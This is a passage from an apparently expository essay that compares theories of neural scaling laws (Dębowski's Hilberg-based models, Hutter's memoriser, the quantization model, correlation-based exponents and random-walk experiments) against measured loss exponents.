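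Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured the size of this problem on four published sets of training runs. For each set, they looked for parameter values that fitted the data at least as well as the result of the standard procedure, then compared the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits beyond the range of the data. The two fits' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. An exponent from a single fit is therefore weak evidence for or against a theory, and the standard errors in the Chinchilla refit probably understate the uncertainty.

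### How parameters should grow with data

The ratio of the two exponents determines how to divide computing power between a larger model and a longer training run. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* recommends increasing model size and training data at the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that, under the additive law, the best number of tokens per parameter scales as computing power raised to the exponent (γ_N − γ_T)/(γ_N + γ_T). The two measured exponents are nearly equal, so the best number of tokens per parameter is nearly constant.

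In the toy model this exponent is 1/(2c + 1), which is always positive. With c = 3, which makes γ_N close to the Chinchilla value, it is 1/7, so the best number of tokens per parameter grows tenfold when computing power grows ten-million-fold. On Farseer, however, Videau and colleagues estimated directly from the loss surface that this number falls as computing power grows, with an exponent of about −0.14. Their fit to SK-Grid implies that it rises, so they conclude that the direction depends on the data and the architecture.

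### An estimate from compressed text

One can also predict both exponents from the Hilberg exponent of real text, without training a language model. In the December 2025 paper, Dębowski takes β ≈ 0.8 from the earlier compression experiments and obtains γ_T = 1 − β = 0.2 and γ_N = (1 − β)/β = 0.25. In the multiperiodic model this corresponds to c = 4. The same formulas hold for Santa Fe processes with independent draws, where they describe the loss above a positive floor, so it is fair to compare these predictions with the later measurements.

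The estimate is far from the 2020 exponents, but close to the additive fit on Farseer (0.24 and 0.27) and to the SK-Grid fit with the power k (0.20 and 0.23). This agreement is encouraging, but it is weak support because the fits vary so much. Dębowski compares his estimate only with the 2020 values, and says that the compression experiments used billions of tokens while Kaplan and colleagues used trillions. But Kaplan and colleagues' largest training set had only 23 billion tokens, so this cannot explain the gap.

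Dębowski also writes that later experiments, including those of Hoffmann and colleagues, support γ_T < γ_N. The Chinchilla refit and the Farseer fit with the power k both contradict this. He is more cautious about the exponents' values. He notes the "huge variation" in published exponents, sometimes within a single paper, and concludes that theory probably cannot explain all of it. The parameter count may partly explain the variation, since a real-valued parameter can hold any number of bits and models may differ in how much of that capacity they use.

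## How does the model compare with Hutter's theory, the quantization model and later derivations?

Two other theories give the same exponents as Dębowski's memoriser. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) came two years before Dębowski's paper and derived a power law for a learner that stores labels. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) came a month after Dębowski's paper, replaced stored facts with skills, and tested the idea on trained networks. In the table, ε is the amount by which Zipf's exponent exceeds 1, which is 1/c in Dębowski's model.

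| | Hutter | Dębowski (2023) | Michaud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Independent draws from Zipf's law, each with a fixed label | Santa Fe process run by a clock | Any task that uses skills with Zipf frequencies |
| Learner | Stores every label it sees | Stores a seed and a bit for each of the commonest numbers | Learns skills in order of frequency |
| Loss | Error rate on labels | Cross entropy | Any average loss |
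| Resource varied | Data | Data and parameters | Data, parameters and training steps |
| Entropy rate | Positive, but the learner need not predict the draws | Zero | Unspecified |
| Exponents | γ_T = ε/(1 + ε) | γ_N = 1/c, γ_T = 1/(c + 1) | γ_N = ε, γ_T = ε/(1 + ε) |

### Hutter's memoriser

Hutter started from the fact that the error of language models falls much more slowly than earlier theory predicts. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, the error normally falls as T^(−1/2) or T^(−1). He conjectured that the small measured exponents require data of unbounded complexity, so that there is always something left to learn.

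In his model, each example is a natural number k with a label that never changes. The learner stores every pair it sees and makes an error exactly when a number is new. If p_k is the share of number k, the expected error after T examples is

Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^T

Each term is the probability that k comes up next times the probability that it has not come up before. Numbers with probability well above 1/T have almost certainly appeared. When p_k falls as k^(−(1+ε)), the numbers that have not appeared are mostly those above about T^(1/(1+ε)). Their total probability scales as this threshold raised to the power −ε, so the error falls as T^(−ε/(1+ε)). Setting ε = 1/c makes the exponent ε/(1+ε) equal to 1/(c + 1), Dębowski's data exponent.

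The exponent therefore comes from the frequencies, not the clock, although the clock changes the constant. Suppose number k has the share 1/(k(k + 1)), as in Dębowski's source with c = 1. A million independent draws contain about 1,770 distinct numbers on average, the same as a million tokens from the clock with all seeds equal to 1. But the clock introduces the numbers in order, while independent draws include some rare numbers and miss some more common ones. The numbers not yet seen therefore make up 0.00089 of later draws on average, compared with 0.00056 of the clock's tokens in the long run.

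Dębowski added the limit on parameters and a source with h = 0. He remarks in the 2023 manuscript that Hutter missed the relation between γ_T and γ_N because Hutter considered only a learner with unlimited memory.

Hutter also asked how much the result depends on Zipf's law. If the shares fall exponentially with k, the error falls as 1/T. If they fall even faster, the error still roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 1. Power laws are therefore common in his model, but exponents as small as the measured ones require a heavy tail of rare items. Noisy labels add an error floor and a term that falls as T^(−1/2) or T^(−1), depending on the loss, but don't change the Zipf term.

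Hutter's results on variance show that the errors from a single run are very noisy. A prediction is either right or wrong, so when the expected error is 1 per cent, the standard deviation of one prediction's error is about 10 per cent. Smoothing the curve by averaging each prediction's error across runs would take many more than a hundred runs. One long run is enough if the errors are averaged over its course, because the noise relative to the mean then falls as T^(−1/(2+2ε)).

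### Skills instead of stored bits

Michaud and colleagues assume that prediction breaks into discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. If the share of predictions that use the kth most used quantum falls as k^(−(1+ε)), the loss of a network that has learned n quanta exceeds its floor by an amount proportional to n^(−ε).

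If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and γ_N = ε. If a network also needs τ examples to learn a quantum, the rarest quantum it learns has a share of about τ/T, so n grows as T^(1/(1+ε)) and γ_T = ε/(1 + ε). The logarithm in Dębowski's cross entropy also appears if the loss on an unlearned quantum is −ln p_k, because the overall loss then contains a term proportional to n^(−ε) ln n.

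A stored bit helps only when the same number comes up again, and it always gives the same answer. A skill such as addition gives different answers to different inputs, including sums that never occurred in the training text. The quantization model can therefore describe a network that can generalise, which Dębowski's learner cannot. However, the quantization model assumes that τ examples are enough to learn a skill, and doesn't explain how a network learns it from them. Because it treats each skill as either present or absent, its algebra is the same as for stored bits, so the agreement between the two theories is not independent support for either.

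Michaud and colleagues go furthest beyond Dębowski in their experiments, as he trained no network. Their artificial task, multitask sparse parity, has 500 subtasks. In each, a network receives 100 random bits and has to tell whether the number of 1s in three positions is odd or even. The three positions depend on the subtask, and the network has to discover them. A hundred bits have about 10^30 combinations, so storing answers is useless. The frequencies of the subtasks followed Zipf's law with ε = 0.4. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and the training sets had 10,000 to 5 million examples.

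The average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. The loss on a single subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly, usually earlier for more frequent subtasks, so a smooth curve can be the sum of many abrupt ones.

The exponents matched less well. The exponent for training steps was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than assumed in the theory. The data exponent was also well above the prediction when ε was small. The researchers suspect that they stopped training too early, at the lowest average loss, before the networks had learned some of the subtasks. The number of subtasks learned, including those learned after that point, did grow roughly as T^(1/(1+ε)). I think these results are good evidence that the mechanism can operate in a real network, but they also suggest that the details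 of training can shift the exponents.

The evidence for natural language is much weaker. The researchers tested seven Pythia language models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. The loss of the six smaller models fell with an exponent of 0.083, and the largest did not fit the trend. From this exponent, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.077 in training steps, but the measured values were between 0.037 and 0.06. Some tokens became predictable abruptly at one model size. Most improved at several sizes, which would mean that several quanta contribute to each prediction, contrary to the simple model.

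They also tried to find the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped those with similar loss gradients (the directions in which training would change the parameters). Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Ranked by size, the groups shrank roughly as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, while the loss curve implies 1.083. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and call the two values compatible. But scaling depends on how far the exponent exceeds 1, and 0.24 is about three times 0.083. On sparse parity, where the true exponent was 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1, so the method cannot yet test the theory's prediction for language.

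### From Zipf's law to a limit on the loss

In the December 2025 paper, Dębowski leaves out the clock and asks what properties a source of text must have for a scaling law to follow. He derives Heaps' law from Zipf's, Hilberg's law from Heaps', and neural scaling from Hilberg's law. Because the loss depends on what is still new after T tokens, he needs versions of Heaps' and Hilberg's laws that describe the rate of growth as well as the total. The current version presents this derivation as five theorems with different assumptions.

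If Zipf's exponent is 1/β and the draws are independent, the chance that the next token is a new type falls as T^(−(1−β)). To get from Zipf's law to Heaps' law for dependent text, Dębowski has to limit how strongly a type clusters. Given that type k has occurred, its probability at any later position must be at most a constant times p_k^δ, with δ ≤ 1. Independent draws and sources with finitely many states satisfy this with δ = 1. Real words come in bursts, which may require a smaller δ, and this weakens the guarantee to T^(−(1−β)/δ). With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, for instance, the decay exponent is 0.4 instead of 0.2.

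The step from Heaps' law to Hilberg's law needs the Santa Fe decomposition, which I think is the hardest assumption to defend for real text. Each token must translate into a number and a fact without losing anything. The narration, which is the sequence of numbers, must be stationary, ergodic and independent of the facts. Each fact must also remain uncertain by some minimum amount even to a reader who knows all the earlier ones. The uncertainty about the next s tokens then has two parts. Not knowing what the text will mention contributes at least hs, and each new fact contributes at least the minimum amount. Hilberg's law concerns only the second part, so h can now be positive and becomes the floor of the loss.

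**Hilberg to neural scaling.** Suppose the entropy of T tokens is hT + AT^β. The uncertainty about the next token is then

H(T + 1) − H(T) ≈ h + βA/T^(1−β)

A learner that has seen only these T tokens cannot have an expected loss below this amount. Its loss above h therefore falls no faster than T^(−(1−β)), so γ_T ≤ 1 − β. For example, with A = 1 and β = 1/2, a loss that exceeded h by T^(−0.6) would drop below the remaining uncertainty after 1,024 tokens, which is impossible. A learner that extracted everything useful from the text would reach γ_T = 1 − β, which is why Hilberg's law suggests that value.

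A similar argument covers parameters. If each parameter holds a bounded amount of information, N parameters can reduce the uncertainty about a block of s tokens by at most some multiple of N. In suitable units this is AN, so the loss per token above h is at least

A(s^(β−1) − N/s)

The expression is negative for short blocks, so it gives no limit there. It is largest at s = (N/(1 − β))^(1/β), where it equals βA s^(β−1). This maximum falls as N^(−(1−β)/β), so γ_N ≤ (1 − β)/β. The 2023 memoriser reaches both limits on the multiperiodic source.

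The theorem also has a term for computing power, but I doubt it adds anything. Dębowski represents computing power by the entropy of the trained model given its training text, which is the randomness that training adds. He admits that this is fragile. A training procedure with no random choices has zero entropy in this sense, however long it runs. If the random choices are independent of the text, they carry no information about what comes next, so the data limit holds without the extra term. The chain therefore gives no scaling law for computing power.

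The theorems prove a limit on how fast the loss can fall. Under their assumptions, rare facts keep appearing, and no learner can avoid the loss incurred when it first encounters them. The theorems don't show whether a neural network gets close to this limit or even follows a power law.

### Exponents from measured text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, try to predict the performance that networks actually achieve. They set aside theories based on the spectra of fixed features, because language models learn their features during training. In their account, more data helps because it lets a model use words further back in the text.

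The idea builds on work with artificial grammars. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares one such model with Hutter's. In the grammar model, a learner picks up a grammatical rule once the correlations the rule causes become detectable in the training data, and the error follows an S-shaped curve.

Cagnetta and colleagues apply the same criterion to pairs of tokens in real text. Suppose the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−b). An estimate from T tokens has random noise of about T^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations up to a distance of about T^(1/(2b)). Suppose also that the uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its floor as n^(−a). Substituting the distance for n gives

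γ_T = a/(2b)

This requires the model to learn quickly how to use the tokens within that distance, so that the distance itself is what limits the loss. They tested the formula on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Text | a | b | Predicted γ_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
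| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the error when the fits used up to the first 10 of the 12 points on TinyStories and up to all 8 on WikiText. The formula also implies that the loss curves for different context lengths coincide after rescaling, and they largely did.

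This is a more demanding test than any Dębowski's model has passed, but it has two limitations. First, b comes from counting pairs of tokens, while a comes from the losses of trained models, because nobody can count contexts of dozens of tokens directly. This is less worrying because different kinds of model gave similar values of a. Second, the usable distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and on WikiText the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens.

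The exponent a corresponds to 1 − β in Hilberg's law. If the same law held up to the length of the training text, Dębowski's limit on γ_T would be 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText. The predicted exponents are a little over half of these limits, so the two results are compatible. These transformers would then be learning much more slowly than the entropy of the text permits.

The two mechanisms are still different. Cagnetta and colleagues call Dębowski's construction highly stylised and doubt how well it captures long-range dependence. Their formula does not cover his sources. In a Santa Fe process with fixed bits and independent draws, tokens are uncorrelated, yet the memoriser's loss above the floor follows a power law. With the clock and c = 1, the number 1 recurs at every even distance, so the correlations never decay and b would be zero. Real text presumably contains both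 facts that a model can memorise and context that it can use for prediction.

### Scaling without power laws in the data

All these derivations start from a power law in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that networks can show scaling laws without one. They trained networks to predict the next node in random walks along the edges of a graph. The important case is the Erdős–Rényi graph, whose edges are placed at random. The graphs ranged from 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges to 50,000 nodes and 2 million edges. An unbiased walk on such a graph visits most nodes about equally often, and its correlations follow no power law, but the loss still followed one. The researchers also found scaling laws on graphs with a few highly connected nodes and on graphs built from pairs of adjacent words in real text.

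This refutes the claim that a network's loss can follow a power law only if the data do. It is consistent with the claim that, under the assumptions of Hutter or Dębowski, power laws in the data are sufficient for a power law in the loss. It is also consistent with the theorems of the December 2025 paper, which set no power-law limit on the loss for a walk on a finite graph, because such a walk has finitely many states and does not obey Hilberg's law.

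The graph results may hold only over a limited range. A graph with 5,000 edges has at most 10,000 possible steps to learn, so by Hutter's argument about finite models, a good learner's loss above the floor should eventually fall as 1/T. But every measured scaling law for language also covers a limited range. If networks produce similar curves on data without Zipf's law, a straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence that Zipf's law is the cause. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might develop in a network's internal activations during training, but they have not yet examined this possibility.
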